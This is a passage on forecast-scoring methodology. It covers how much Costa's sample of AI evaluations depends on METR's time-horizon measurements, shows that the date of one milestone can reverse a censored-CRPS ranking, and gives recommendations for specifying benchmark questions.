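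Depending on few sources is also a problem of correlation. Of 71 substantive measurements in Costa's sample, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, and the inverse of that is 1.85, so the 16 sources are equivalent to fewer than two equal ones. This somewhat overstates the concentration, because METR's 52 measurements are results for 26 systems at both 50% and 80% reliability. Counting each system once would lower METR's share from 73% to 58%. Costa also chose the sample for a particular analysis, so these shares don't describe AI evaluation as a whole. But if METR's tasks happen to suit current models unusually well, every milestone defined by them will come early, and forecasters who expected fast progress will benefit on each one.

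An error in one date can change a ranking. At year 3, Late leads Early on the censored CRPS because D hasn't happened. If another version of the test had put D at year 2, Early would lead by 0.293 to 0.355. Early would lead for any D date more than about seven months before the scoring date. A significance test wouldn't reveal this, since it's calculated as if the recorded dates were correct.

Costa recommends that a forecast name the benchmark version, the exact model, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and how to convert results if the version changes. Questions about milestones need the same details, plus the name of the evaluator whose result counts. If an old question lacks these details, the scorer can still calculate scores under each defensible date for the milestone and check whether the same forecaster scores best each time.
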